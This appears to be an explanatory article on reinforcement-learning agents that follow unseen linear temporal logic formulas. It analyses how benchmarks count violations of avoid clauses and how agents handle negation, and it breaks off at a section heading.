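# Ignored avoid clauses and misread negation in agents that follow unseen temporal logic formulas

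## How a formula tells an agent what to avoid

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions in some environment, by giving it a numerical reward for the results of its actions. In the textbook case, the agent learns a single task. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained agents that take the task as an input. Such an agent receives a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) at the start of a run. LTL is a formal language for statements about sequences of events and goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. The agent's policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, takes the formula into account at every step. One formula might require a simulated robot to visit a blue zone and then a green one. Another might also forbid it to enter a yellow zone on the way.

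Many of these agents learn to reach goals better than they learn to avoid what the formula forbids. They cross a forbidden zone on the way to the goal, or they make mistakes when an instruction contains the word "not". These failures are hard to count because linear temporal logic (LTL) can express a prohibition in several ways, and a run can permanently violate only some of them.

### Formulas the agent has never seen

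Logic has practical advantages over English as a language for instructions. A formula has one exact meaning, and a program can generate millions of formulas and check whether a run satisfies them, so nobody has to write instructions and rewards by hand. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on a new random formula in every episode (one run from a fresh start). The paper's family of tasks with something to avoid has more than 970 million members, so a formula drawn for a test is almost always new to the agent. An agent that carries out a formula it has not trained on does so zero-shot. The paper also tested the agent on formulas larger than any in training, with up to six levels of nesting compared with at most three in training.

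Zero-shot here means that the agent is given a task that arranges a fixed vocabulary in a new way. In training, it has already gone to yellow zones and avoided them many times. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this generalisation over the structure of formulas from generalisation over parameters, such as the exact position to which a robot arm must carry an object. Even an unseen structure can be partly familiar. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of its unseen test formulas break down into sequences of subgoals that one of the tested agents had probably practised.

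### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Two small environments from *LTL2Action* have become the standard tests for these agents. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid on which twelve letters appear twice each. The agent sees the whole grid, moves one square at a time, reappears on the opposite side if it steps off the edge, and has 75 steps. ZoneEnv is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two each of blue, green, magenta and yellow. A robot steers and accelerates across it for at most 1,000 steps and senses the zones by lidar, which measures distances in a ring of directions.

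Both environments shuffle the positions at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each letter and colour appears twice, so an agent that has to reach blue can enter either blue zone, but an agent that has to avoid magenta must keep out of both magenta zones. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) has since added harder variants, including moving zones, wheeled and four-legged robots, and a robot arm.

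### Propositions, labels and operators

The smallest parts of an LTL formula are propositions, basic facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in a blue zone". The formula does not mention coordinates or lidar readings, so a labelling function connects the propositions to the environment. It takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true there, called an assignment. For example, it returns {blue} inside a blue zone and the empty set on bare floor. The function is written L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Vaezipoor and colleagues compare it to a collection of event detectors. It turns a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … into a sequence of assignments L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula is true or false of that sequence.

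Researchers in this field generally assume that the labelling function is known and makes no mistakes. Under this assumption, the event detectors identify the colour correctly even when a robot drives into a yellow zone. The policy still has to work out from its own sensors where the yellow zones are and act on that.

Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or") and with these operators:

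- ¬a: a is false.
- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later moment.
- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later moment.
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some moment, and a is true at every moment before that.

An avoid clause, the part of a formula that forbids something, takes one of two forms. G¬a forbids a forever, and ¬a U b forbids a until b happens. The second form also requires b to happen, so a robot that stays on bare floor forever fails ¬yellow U blue even though it never enters a forbidden zone. The prohibition applies only before b happens, so a robot that first enters a blue zone and an overlapping yellow zone in the same step satisfies the formula. Zones don't overlap in the standard ZoneEnv, but the moving zones in *SpecRLBench* can overlap for a while.

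### One formula, state by state

Consider a formula that both Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, and Guo and colleagues use as a test in ZoneEnv:

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green)

The formula requires the agent to stay out of magenta and yellow until it is in blue, and to reach green at some point from then on. The agent needs memory to follow it, because whether it must avoid magenta depends on whether it has been to blue. A Büchi automaton supplies that memory. It is a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with the assignments that trigger it. The automaton reads the run one assignment at a time and accepts an infinite run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Standard software can build such an automaton from any LTL formula.

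For this formula one can build it by hand with a rewriting rule called progression, which Vaezipoor and colleagues use to keep track of what remains of a task. If σ is the assignment at the current step, then

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

At each step, either the right-hand side of the "until" has begun to come true, or the left-hand side holds for now and the whole "until" carries over to the next step.

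Suppose the robot starts on bare floor. Blue is false, so the first option fails. The robot is in neither magenta nor yellow, so the formula carries over unchanged and the automaton stays in its start state. Visiting green before blue has the same effect. If the robot enters yellow or magenta, both options fail, the formula becomes "false", and the automaton moves to a state that no arrow leaves. If the robot enters blue, progression gives "F green, or the original formula". Any run that satisfies the original formula also reaches green, so this simplifies to F green, and the automaton moves to a new state. From there, a visit to green turns the formula into "true", which is the accepting state, and every other assignment leaves the automaton where it is.

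A state's reach set contains the assignments that advance the task, and its avoid set contains the assignments the agent must stay away from.

| State | What remains of the task | Reach set | Avoid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the whole formula | {blue} | {magenta}, {yellow} |
| After blue | F green | {green} | empty |
| Done | nothing | any assignment | empty |
| Broken | impossible to satisfy | none | none |

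At the start, four of the eight zones on the plane are forbidden, two are goals and two do not matter. The prohibition ends once the robot has touched blue. The robot may then drive through magenta on its way to green and still satisfy the formula. Someone who took the formula to mean "never touch magenta" would wrongly record a violation, and an agent that learned the same reading would make needless detours.

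G¬magenta, by contrast, stays unchanged under progression at every step outside magenta and becomes "false" at the first step inside. Adding it to the formula above also puts magenta in the avoid sets of the "after blue" and "done" states, where it remains for the whole run. Benchmarks usually pair such permanent prohibitions with recurring goals. For example, GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G¬(yellow ∨ magenta) requires the robot to keep revisiting blue and green without ever entering yellow or magenta.

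The literature has two definitions of the avoid set, which agree on the worked example but not on every formula. Jackermeier and Abate first choose a path through the automaton. At each state on the path, their avoid set contains every assignment that moves the automaton to a new state other than the next one on the path. For example, F blue ∧ F green asks the agent to visit both zones in either order. On the path that visits blue first, green is in the avoid set, even though visiting green first would also be progress. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo and colleagues put an assignment in the avoid set only if it leads off every accepting path, so green is not included. An assignment's being in the avoid set corresponds to breaking the formula only under this narrower definition.

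A fixed procedure builds the automaton from the formula, so an agent that relies on the automaton gets correct information about what is forbidden at each moment, and any violation comes from how the policy uses that information. The LTL2Action agent has a harder job because it takes in the formula itself, as a tree of symbols. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that its policy has to learn from experience what the temporal operators mean.

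### Prohibitions that a run can break for good

The "broken" state in the table corresponds to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi's general notion of a bad prefix, a finite stretch of behaviour after which the formula can no longer come true. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a monitor never leaves this verdict once it reaches it, because any continuation of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix.

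The formula ¬a U b has bad prefixes. One is two steps on bare floor followed by a step onto a, because the agent has reached a before b and no later visit to b can change that order. G¬a also has bad prefixes, since any visit to a permanently violates it.

The formula F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) means that the agent must at some point be at a, and from there avoid b until it reaches c. It contains the same kind of clause, ¬b U c, but it has no bad prefix, because any run can still satisfy the formula by continuing with a step onto a and then a step onto c. After a visit to a, progression leaves "¬b U c, or the original formula". If the agent then steps on b, the first half becomes false and the original formula remains. The automaton goes back to its start state, and the agent can return to a and try again.

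Logicians call a property of this sort, which every finite run can be extended to satisfy, a liveness property. A safety property is one where every violating run has a bad prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a classic theorem that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For ¬a U b, the safety part is that a does not come before b, and the liveness part is that b comes at some point. All the bad prefixes come from the safety part. In F(a ∧ (¬b U c)), the outer "eventually" removes the safety part, so stepping on b only delays the agent.

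Formulas of this type are common in the test suites. For example, both *DeepLTL* and *One Subgoal at a Time* include F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d. An agent that entered b several times would still satisfy this formula if it later went from a to c once without entering b, and visited d at some point.

### "Avoid x" and "find something that is not x"

The symbol ¬ can also appear in the formula for what to reach. Jackermeier and colleagues describe each step through the automaton with two formulas, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid, and in one of their examples the formula for what to reach is a ∧ ¬c. With four propositions a, b, c and d, it is true of exactly four assignments: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The ¬c requires c to be false when the agent reaches the goal, but does not by itself forbid the agent to pass through c beforehand.

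A negated instruction such as "find a thing that is not a box" uses negation to describe the goal. An agent standing on an empty square would immediately satisfy F ¬box, so the intended meaning is closer to F(object ∧ ¬box). Under this second formula, touching the box neither completes the task nor violates the formula.

An avoid clause and a negated instruction require different skills. With ¬yellow U blue, the agent has a named target and a named hazard, and it must route around the hazard to reach the target. "Not a box" names no target, so the agent must infer that any other object will do, perhaps including objects it has never seen in such an instruction. An agent could reliably avoid yellow zones and still walk up to the box because "box" is the only noun it was given. Researchers therefore test the two skills with different experiments, and a good result on one is weak evidence about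 the other.

### Success, violation and unfinished runs

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but an episode in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv stops. A three-valued version of the logic, which Amjad and colleagues analyse, deals with the mismatch. It calls a formula true of a finite run if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. The same division gives three rates for an agent:

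- The success rate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula.
- The violation rate is the share that break it for good, which is to say that they contain a bad prefix.
- The unfinished rate is the share that do neither before the episode ends.

*SpecRLBench* and *One Subgoal at a Time* both report the first two and label the rest "others". In *SpecRLBench*, Guo and colleagues attribute the rest to the limit on episode length. In Jackermeier and Abate's ZoneEnv, hitting a wall also ends the episode, and a run that ends this way may have neither satisfied nor broken its formula.

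A success rate alone doesn't distinguish runs that violate the formula from runs that don't finish. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, the DeepLTL agent succeeds on the worked example in 88% of runs and violates it in 9%. On a LetterWorld formula with three nested prohibitions, it succeeds in 81% of runs and violates the formula in only 1%. Judged by success rate, the agent looks worse on the LetterWorld formula, even though it violates that formula far less often. The distinction matters because more time might let an unfinished run succeed but can't undo a violation. The original evaluation of DeepLTL reports a 90% success rate on the worked example and the average number of steps, but not how the other 10% of runs ended.

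The violation rate can also mislead on its own, because a robot that never moves from bare floor has a violation rate of zero. No finite run can count as a success for formulas that combine a permanent prohibition with recurring goals, so in *SpecRLBench* Guo and colleagues set the success rate for these formulas to zero and report violations alongside the number of times the agent completed its round of goals.

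Formulas without bad prefixes also distort the figures, because their violation rate is zero whatever the agent does. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo and colleagues average the LTL2Action agent's violation rate over four LetterWorld formulas. The agent violated two of them in 14% of runs each, but the other two have no bad prefix, so the average was 7%.

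## Benchmark runs that count violations

The 7% figure for LTL2Action comes from *One Subgoal at a Time*. Guo and colleagues tested five agents on sixteen formulas that an agent can satisfy in finite time, eight in LetterWorld (φ1 to φ8) and eight in ZoneEnv (φ9 to φ16). They trained each agent with five random seeds, for 15 million steps per seed, and ran each trained copy 100 times on every formula. Each printed rate therefore covers 500 runs, and a violation rate printed as 0.00 can include up to two violations.

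### Two agents that take in the whole task at once

The five agents differ in how the policy receives information about what to avoid. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, Guo and colleagues' own agent, give the policy an avoid set separate from the reach set. GCRL-LTL, from Qiu, Mao and Zhu's *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), learns to reach one proposition at a time and searches the automaton for a sequence of propositions to chain together. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings have no separate avoid set. They encode the whole remaining task as a single vector, from which the policy must infer which zones are goals and which are hazards.

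LTL2Action represents the formula as a tree in which each operator and proposition is a node. At every step, progression rewrites the formula according to what has just happened. A graph neural network, which passes numbers along the edges of a graph, then condenses the tree into a list of numbers. The policy uses this list and its observations of the environment to pick an action. In the tree for ¬yellow U blue, "blue" is directly under the "until" node, while "yellow" is under a "not" node, which is under the "until" node. The goal and the hazard are the same kind of node and are distinguished only by their positions in the tree. The network has to learn from rewards that a "not" above a colour means the agent should avoid that colour.

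Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues introduced RAD-embeddings in 2024. The method replaces the formula with a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram in which each assignment leads to exactly one next state and which accepts or rejects finite runs. A graph neural network condenses this diagram into one list of numbers. The network trains in advance on random automata built from reach-and-avoid tasks (RAD stands for "reach-avoid derived"), and the policy then learns to act on its output. The automaton already contains the consequences of each event, so this agent does not have to learn what "until" means. It still has to infer from the list of numbers which colours lead to the broken state. It also cannot take on endless tasks, because this kind of automaton cannot express them.

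Earlier tests by Jackermeier and Abate suggest that avoid clauses are a particular problem for LTL2Action. In LetterWorld, the agent visited twelve letters in a given order in 89% of runs. When the task had only six letters to visit but a different letter to avoid on the way to each, its success rate fell to 13%. DeepLTL's rate fell from 98% to 95%, and GCRL-LTL's from 93% to 62%. These success rates don't separate violations from timeouts. LTL2Action's successful runs on the second task took 56 of the 75 available steps on average, so some of its failures were probably timeouts.

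### Nine formulas that a run can break, and seven that it cannot

Guo and colleagues' tests separate slow runs from violations, but the separation only works for formulas with a bad prefix. Seven of the sixteen have none. Six of these (φ1, φ5, φ6, φ13, φ14 and φ16) put every prohibition inside an "eventually", as in F(a ∧ (¬b U c)), so the agent can always start the attempt again. The remaining one is φ4:

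(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ⇒ F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i)

The arrow ⇒ means "if … then". An agent that steps on a, b, c or d before it completes the right-hand side must at some point visit e, f and g in that order. The formula sets no deadline for this, so any finite run can still satisfy it by continuing with e, f, g, h and i.

Some of the apparent prohibitions in this group forbid nothing. For example, the clause F(¬(f ∨ g ∨ h) U a) in φ5 means the same as F a, although it looks like an instruction to avoid f, g and h on the way to a. An "until" is true whenever its right-hand side is true, whatever happened earlier, so the clause is satisfied as soon as the agent stands on a. For the same reason, F(¬green U yellow) in φ13 means F yellow.

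Guo and colleagues took half of their formulas from the DeepLTL paper and wrote the other eight themselves. They wanted longer sequences and stricter safety requirements, meaning more propositions under a negation. Five of those eight have no bad prefix. Adding negations to a formula doesn't make it easier to violate if they are all inside an "eventually".

These are the nine formulas that a run can break:

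| | Formula | Simplest way to break it for good |
|---|---|---|
| φ2 | F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | f before d |
| φ3 | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | a before b |
| φ7 | ¬(j ∨ b ∨ d) U (a ∧ (¬c U (f ∧ F(g ∧ (¬d U e))))) | j, b or d before a |
| φ8 | ¬(f ∨ g) U (a ∧ (¬b U c) ∧ F(d ∧ (¬e U f))) | f or g before a |
| φ9 | F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | blue before green |
| φ10 | ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | magenta or yellow before blue |
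| φ11 | ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | green before the task is complete |
| φ12 | (green ∨ blue ⇒ (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | green or blue, then yellow with no magenta in between |
| φ15 | ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F(green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))) | magenta or yellow before blue |

Even some of these formulas can still be satisfied after the agent visits a place it was supposed to avoid. If an agent following φ3 reaches b without touching a and then steps on c, progression restores the original formula, as with F(a ∧ (¬b U c)). The agent can then return to b and try again, provided it still hasn't touched a. It permanently violates the formula only if it touches both c and a before it reaches d. The inner clauses of φ7, φ8 and φ15 also allow the agent to try again after a violation.

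The violation rate for these four formulas therefore mostly measures whether agents obey the outermost prohibition. An agent that often stepped on c on its way from b to d would look slow or unfinished in φ3's results. Counting every entry into the current avoid set would catch this behaviour. This is easy in *SpecRLBench*, whose environments return the full set of true propositions at every step.

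### Violation rates on the breakable formulas

The table gives the share of runs that violated each breakable formula in Guo and colleagues' tests. The bottom two rows are averages of the individual rates. GCRL-LTL's figure for φ15 is an estimate from its published average over φ13 to φ16.

| | LTL2Action | RAD-embeddings | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | 14% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
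| φ3 | 14% | 8% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| φ7 | 33% | 17% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| φ8 | 47% | 13% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| φ9 | 18% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| φ10 | 38% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| φ11 | 8% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| φ12 | 2% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| φ15 | 49% | 2% | about 8% | 12% | 1% |
| Average, nine breakable formulas | 25% | 7% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Average, all sixteen formulas | 14% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 0% |

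Leaving out the formulas that no run can break nearly doubles the average violation rate for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL. The effect is larger within the groups of four formulas that the paper averages. LTL2Action's published average for φ5 to φ8 is 20%, but this combines rates of 33% and 47% with zeros for two formulas that no run can break. DeepLTL's published average for φ13 to φ16 is 3%, but its rate is 12% on φ15, the only one of the four that a run can break.

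Most of DeepLTL's violations on φ15 may happen before the agent reaches blue. The formula begins with the same requirement as φ10, to reach blue without entering magenta or yellow, and DeepLTL violates φ10 in 9% of runs. The comparison is only approximate because the two tasks give the policy different instructions for what to do after blue.

LTL2Action's violation rates also vary widely between seeds. The spread is 30 percentage points for its 49% on φ15 and 22 points for its 47% on φ8. If these spreads are standard deviations, the standard error on φ15 is about 13 points. It is safe to conclude that LTL2Action often violates φ15, but the exact rate is uncertain. DeepLTL's 12% varies less, with a spread of 5 points.

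Two agents with nearly the same success rate can differ widely in how often they violate the formula. On the four breakable LetterWorld formulas, RAD-embeddings succeeds in 81% of runs on average and DeepLTL in 80%, but RAD-embeddings violates the formula in 11% of runs and DeepLTL in 2%. Violations make up about 60% of RAD-embeddings' failures and 9% of DeepLTL's. DeepLTL's other failures are runs that neither violate the formula nor finish.

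In ZoneEnv, by contrast, violations account for about half of DeepLTL's failures on the five breakable formulas. The robot has to steer around zones in continuous space, and a route that clips the edge of a forbidden zone for one step breaks the formula.

An agent can also have a low violation rate because it is slow. RAD-embeddings violates φ15 in 2% of runs and leaves 36% unfinished, while DeepLTL violates it in 12% and leaves 10% unfinished. RAD-embeddings' successful runs take 680 steps on average, out of a maximum of 1,000. Some of its unfinished runs might have ended in a violation if they had lasted longer.

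#### Violations of formulas that cannot break

GCRL-LTL's average violation rate is 7% on the nine breakable formulas and also 7% on the seven others, where every rate should be zero because those formulas can't be broken. It reaches 15% on φ6 and 11% on φ14. These figures must count something other than broken formulas, but the paper doesn't explain what. Walls can't fully explain the figures, because LetterWorld has none.

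One possible cause is how a program follows the automaton. Some Büchi automata are nondeterministic, so one assignment can lead to several states at once. In such an automaton for F(a ∧ (¬b U c)), a visit to a opens a branch that waits for c, while another branch stays at the start in case the attempt fails. A step on b closes the waiting branch, but the formula can still come true through the other one. GenZ-LTL's procedure tracks all the branches. A program that tracked only the waiting branch would record the step on b as a violation.

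If this happened in the GCRL-LTL runs, the agent's figures count broken plans, including some the agent could have repaired, and are therefore stricter than the other agents' figures. Either way, GCRL-LTL's published averages of 11% for φ5 to φ8 and 9% for φ13 to φ16 are not good estimates of how often it permanently violates a formula. LTL2Action also has unexplained rates of 1% to 2% on φ13, φ14 and φ16, but these are too small to affect its averages much.

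#### Harder bodies and more crowded planes

Guo and colleagues repeated the ZoneEnv tests with a four-legged robot instead of the simple one, and compared DeepLTL with GenZ-LTL. DeepLTL now violated φ10 in 39% of runs and succeeded in 3%. It also violated φ15 in 39% of runs, and never succeeded. It never succeeded on φ13, φ14 or φ16 either, and its violation rate on them was zero because no run can violate those formulas.

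GenZ-LTL succeeded on φ10 in 91% of runs and violated it in 9%. On φ15, it succeeded in 89% and violated the formula in 8%. Its violation rates also rose, from 2% and 1% with the simple robot. The comparison is weaker evidence about how well DeepLTL obeys formulas than it appears, because a fall ends the episode, and Guo and colleagues think that DeepLTL's way of penalising falls kept it from learning to walk properly. Both agents also had to control eight joint torques with networks the same size as those used for the simple robot.

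Another test used larger zones or more zones of the forbidden colours. Every agent did worse as the free space shrank, but GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate. This fits the ordinary explanation that obeying an avoid clause takes more precise steering when hazards fill more of the plane.

### Endless tasks with permanent prohibitions

Six further formulas (ψ1 to ψ6) combine a prohibition of the form G¬a with a goal that never ends. Guo and colleagues ran them for 750 steps in LetterWorld and 10,000 in ZoneEnv, ten times the length of a training episode. Any entry into a permanently forbidden zone counted as a violation. All six formulas have bad prefixes (finite runs that already violate the formula), so the results include no formulas guaranteed to score zero violations.

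| ZoneEnv formula | Forbidden zones | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ4: GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | 4 of 8 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| ψ5: GF blue ∧ GF yellow ∧ GF green ∧ G¬magenta | 2 of 8 | 38% | 40% | 3% |
| ψ6: FG yellow ∧ G¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) | 6 of 8 | 13% | 14% | 3% |

In LetterWorld, DeepLTL violated the three formulas in 4% to 9% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 18% to 30%. GenZ-LTL violated ψ2 and ψ3 in 0% of runs.

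DeepLTL's 39% on ψ4 sounds far worse than its 9% on φ10, but the runs are also much longer. A simple way to adjust for length is to assume that every step carries the same risk p, independently of the steps before it. The chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a violation is then (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.61 gives

p = 1 − 0.61^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or one violation in about 20,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a training episode, the risk comes to about 5%. The same calculation gives 0.7% per 1,000 steps for GenZ-LTL. On this assumption, a DeepLTL run of 20,000 steps would have a 63% chance of a violation.

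The adjustment can also account for how much work the agents do. In runs without a violation, DeepLTL completed about 30 rounds of blue and green on ψ4, and GenZ-LTL completed about 55. Under the same assumption, DeepLTL's risk is about 1.6% per round and GenZ-LTL's is about 0.13%, so GenZ-LTL's lower violation rate did not come from moving less.

The assumption of constant risk is probably wrong. On φ10, DeepLTL has to avoid the same two colours as on ψ4, but only until it reaches blue. Its successful runs average 222 steps for the whole task. A risk of 0.00005 per step would produce violations in about 1% of runs of that length, but the measured rate is 9%. The ψ6 results also suggest that risk varies. ψ6 requires the robot to go to yellow and stay there, and in DeepLTL's runs without a violation, the robot spent an average of more than 7,300 steps at the end inside yellow. It faces little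 danger there, so most of the 13% of runs with violations must have failed on the way.

A likely explanation is that the risk depends heavily on the layout. The zones stay in place during a run, and the agents in these tests were deterministic, so they always made the same choice in the same situation. A robot that has found a safe circuit between blue and green will tend to repeat it, whereas a bad layout may cause a violation on the first lap. If so, the figure of 5% per 1,000 steps averages a dangerous start and a safer remainder. It would underestimate the risk of many short runs in new layouts and overestimate the extra risk of letting a successful run continue.

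The number of steps is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues adapted their ZoneEnv from Jackermeier and Abate's version, in which touching a wall ends the episode. If walls ended some of the long runs early, the robots had fewer steps in which to commit a violation, and the true risk per step was higher than calculated.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

All of these violation rates come from tests by Guo and colleagues, who developed GenZ-LTL and had to run the rival agents themselves. Eight of the sixteen formulas also appear in the DeepLTL paper, so part of their work can be checked. The two sets of results do not always agree closely. On φ3, DeepLTL has a success rate of 97% in Jackermeier and Abate's own tests and 81% in Guo and colleagues'.

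The table shows average success rates on the eight shared formulas, four in each environment. The 2024 columns are from Jackermeier and Abate, and the 2025 columns from Guo and colleagues.

| | LetterWorld, 2024 | LetterWorld, 2025 | ZoneEnv, 2024 | ZoneEnv, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 99% | 87% | 93% | 91% |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| LTL2Action | 68% | 62% | 61% | 57% |
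| RAD-embeddings | not tested | 90% | 92% | 94% |

In the rerun, DeepLTL loses 12 points in LetterWorld and almost nothing in ZoneEnv. A general problem with the rerun, such as poor training, would probably have lowered both scores. The two papers differ in how the LetterWorld agent chooses among its four directions. Jackermeier and Abate sampled each move from the policy's probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues had the agent act deterministically.

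An agent that chooses its moves deterministically can get trapped in a grid. If it returns to a square with the same task still ahead of it, it repeats its earlier move and can circle until its 75 steps run out. An agent that samples its moves will eventually leave the circle. The φ3 results fit this explanation. In the 2025 tests, only 1% of DeepLTL's runs violated the formula, while another 18% were unfinished. The successful runs were also shorter in 2025, averaging 9 steps compared with 12. We would expect this pattern if the deterministic agent either went straight to its goals or got stuck, while the sampling agent sometimes wandered but still arrived.

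Guo and colleagues ran DeepLTL in LetterWorld with both sampled and deterministic moves. Sampling raised its success rate, but it also raised its violation rate, because an agent that samples will occasionally step onto a forbidden letter even when its preferred move is safe. They argue that this makes sampling unsuitable for evaluation. An argument for sampling is that the policy was trained that way, so a deterministic test puts it in loops it rarely encountered in training. Reporting both results, with violations and unfinished runs counted separately, avoids having to choose.

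The 16-point gap on φ3 matters less for avoidance than its size suggests. The two papers disagree about how often DeepLTL finishes, but both indicate that it rarely violates this formula, since a success rate of 97% leaves at most 3% for violations.

Other differences seem to be due to chance. LTL2Action's success rate on φ10 fell from 69% in the 2024 tests to 39% in the 2025 tests, but its success rate on φ11 rose from 66% to 82%. Its results vary so much between seeds that gaps of this size can easily occur when each paper uses only five. The 38% violation rate on φ10 comes from the same five seeds as the 39% success rate, and another set might give a much lower figure.

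On ψ5, one of the endless tasks, Jackermeier and Abate report that DeepLTL completed 1.7 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL 1.3. Guo and colleagues report 15.7 and 14.6 for episodes ten times the usual length. If the earlier episodes had the usual 1,000 steps, the two papers agree closely, and there is no sign that the 2025 tests handicapped the older agents in ZoneEnv. The earlier paper doesn't give violation rates for the endless tasks, so the figures of 38% and 40% can't be checked this way.

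The choice of formulas may also bias the results. With the simple robot, LTL2Action's two highest violation rates and DeepLTL's highest on a finite task all come from formulas that Guo and colleagues wrote. But GenZ-LTL also has a lower average violation rate than DeepLTL on the four ZoneEnv formulas from DeepLTL's own paper, at 1% compared with between 4% and 5%.

*SpecRLBench* compares the same five agents again across 19 variants of the environments, and also counts violations separately. It isn't an independent check, because Guo and colleagues made this benchmark too. They again started from each agent's official code and changed some parameters to make the comparison fair. The formulas again mix the two kinds. The ZoneEnv examples include φ11, which a run can break by entering green too early, and a close relative of φ14, which no run can break.

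## Controlled tests of whether agents understand "not"

An agent that enters a forbidden zone may have misread the part of the formula that forbids it, or read it correctly and steered badly. Benchmark runs can't separate these causes. Two groups of researchers therefore made steering easy by putting agents in small spaces with two objects. They gave instructions such as "find something that is not a box" and checked whether the agents applied "not" correctly to a noun that had never followed it in training. Results on such instructions are only indirect evidence of how agents handle avoid clauses.

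### A room with two objects

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. The agent sees the room in first person, has 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects, and receives its instruction as a string of words. Each trial starts with two different objects in random positions. When told to "find a box", the agent earns a reward by going up to the box and keeping its gaze on it. When the instruction is negated, the room still contains a box, but the agent earns the reward by finding the other object.

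The researchers divided the nouns into two groups. They trained the agent on "find a x" with all the nouns, but on "find a not x" with only the first group. They then tested "not" with the second group, which contained eight objects, including a teddy, a toilet roll and a rubber duck. The agent had already learned to find a teddy, so only the combination of "not" and "teddy" was new.

| Nouns practised with "not" | Accuracy on those nouns | Accuracy on held-out nouns |
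|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

An agent that picks one of two objects at random is right half the time, so 0.40 is worse than chance. Slow runs don't explain this, because Hill and colleagues report that after training on six words, the agent was more likely to find the object it was told to avoid than the correct one. When asked for something that was not a teddy, for example, it tended to go to the teddy.

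A simple model helps to interpret the three accuracies. Suppose the agent obeys "not" in a share p of trials, goes by the noun alone in a share q, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

An accuracy of 0.40 means p − q is −0.20, so the agent went by the noun alone 20 percentage points more often than it obeyed "not". The difference is +0.20 after 40 words and +0.56 after 100. Even the best of the three agents fell far short of applying "not" to every noun it knew.

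In a footnote, Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent may instead have taken "not x" to mean the set of other training objects. With six training nouns, "not a bottle" would mean "a basketball, a book, a candle, a comb or a cuboid block". On the training nouns, this reading picks the same objects as the correct one, so the agent earns full reward and training doesn't correct it. The agent never learned such a set for "not a teddy", so this reading gives that phrase no meaning.

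This accounts for the failure, but on its own it would leave the agent guessing, with an accuracy of about 0.50. The tendency to go to the named object probably comes from the positive instructions. During training, the word "teddy" appeared only when the teddy was the goal. When the agent has no usable meaning for the whole phrase, the noun can still trigger the habit of going to the teddy.

The same kind of agent had no such trouble with verbs. Hill and colleagues taught it to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them, and it then lifted the other 12 on instruction with near-perfect accuracy. "Lift" refers to the same action whatever noun follows it. After "not", however, the noun names the object to avoid, so what the agent learned about that noun from positive instructions leads it toward the wrong object.

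The rise from 0.40 to 0.78 may not be due only to the number of words. The set of 40 extends the set of six, but the set of 100 comes from a different catalogue, mostly furniture and household goods, so the last step changes the kind of object as well as the number. Hill and colleagues also don't report the spread between training runs for these three figures, although they do for most of their other comparisons.

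### Reliable and deceptive instructions

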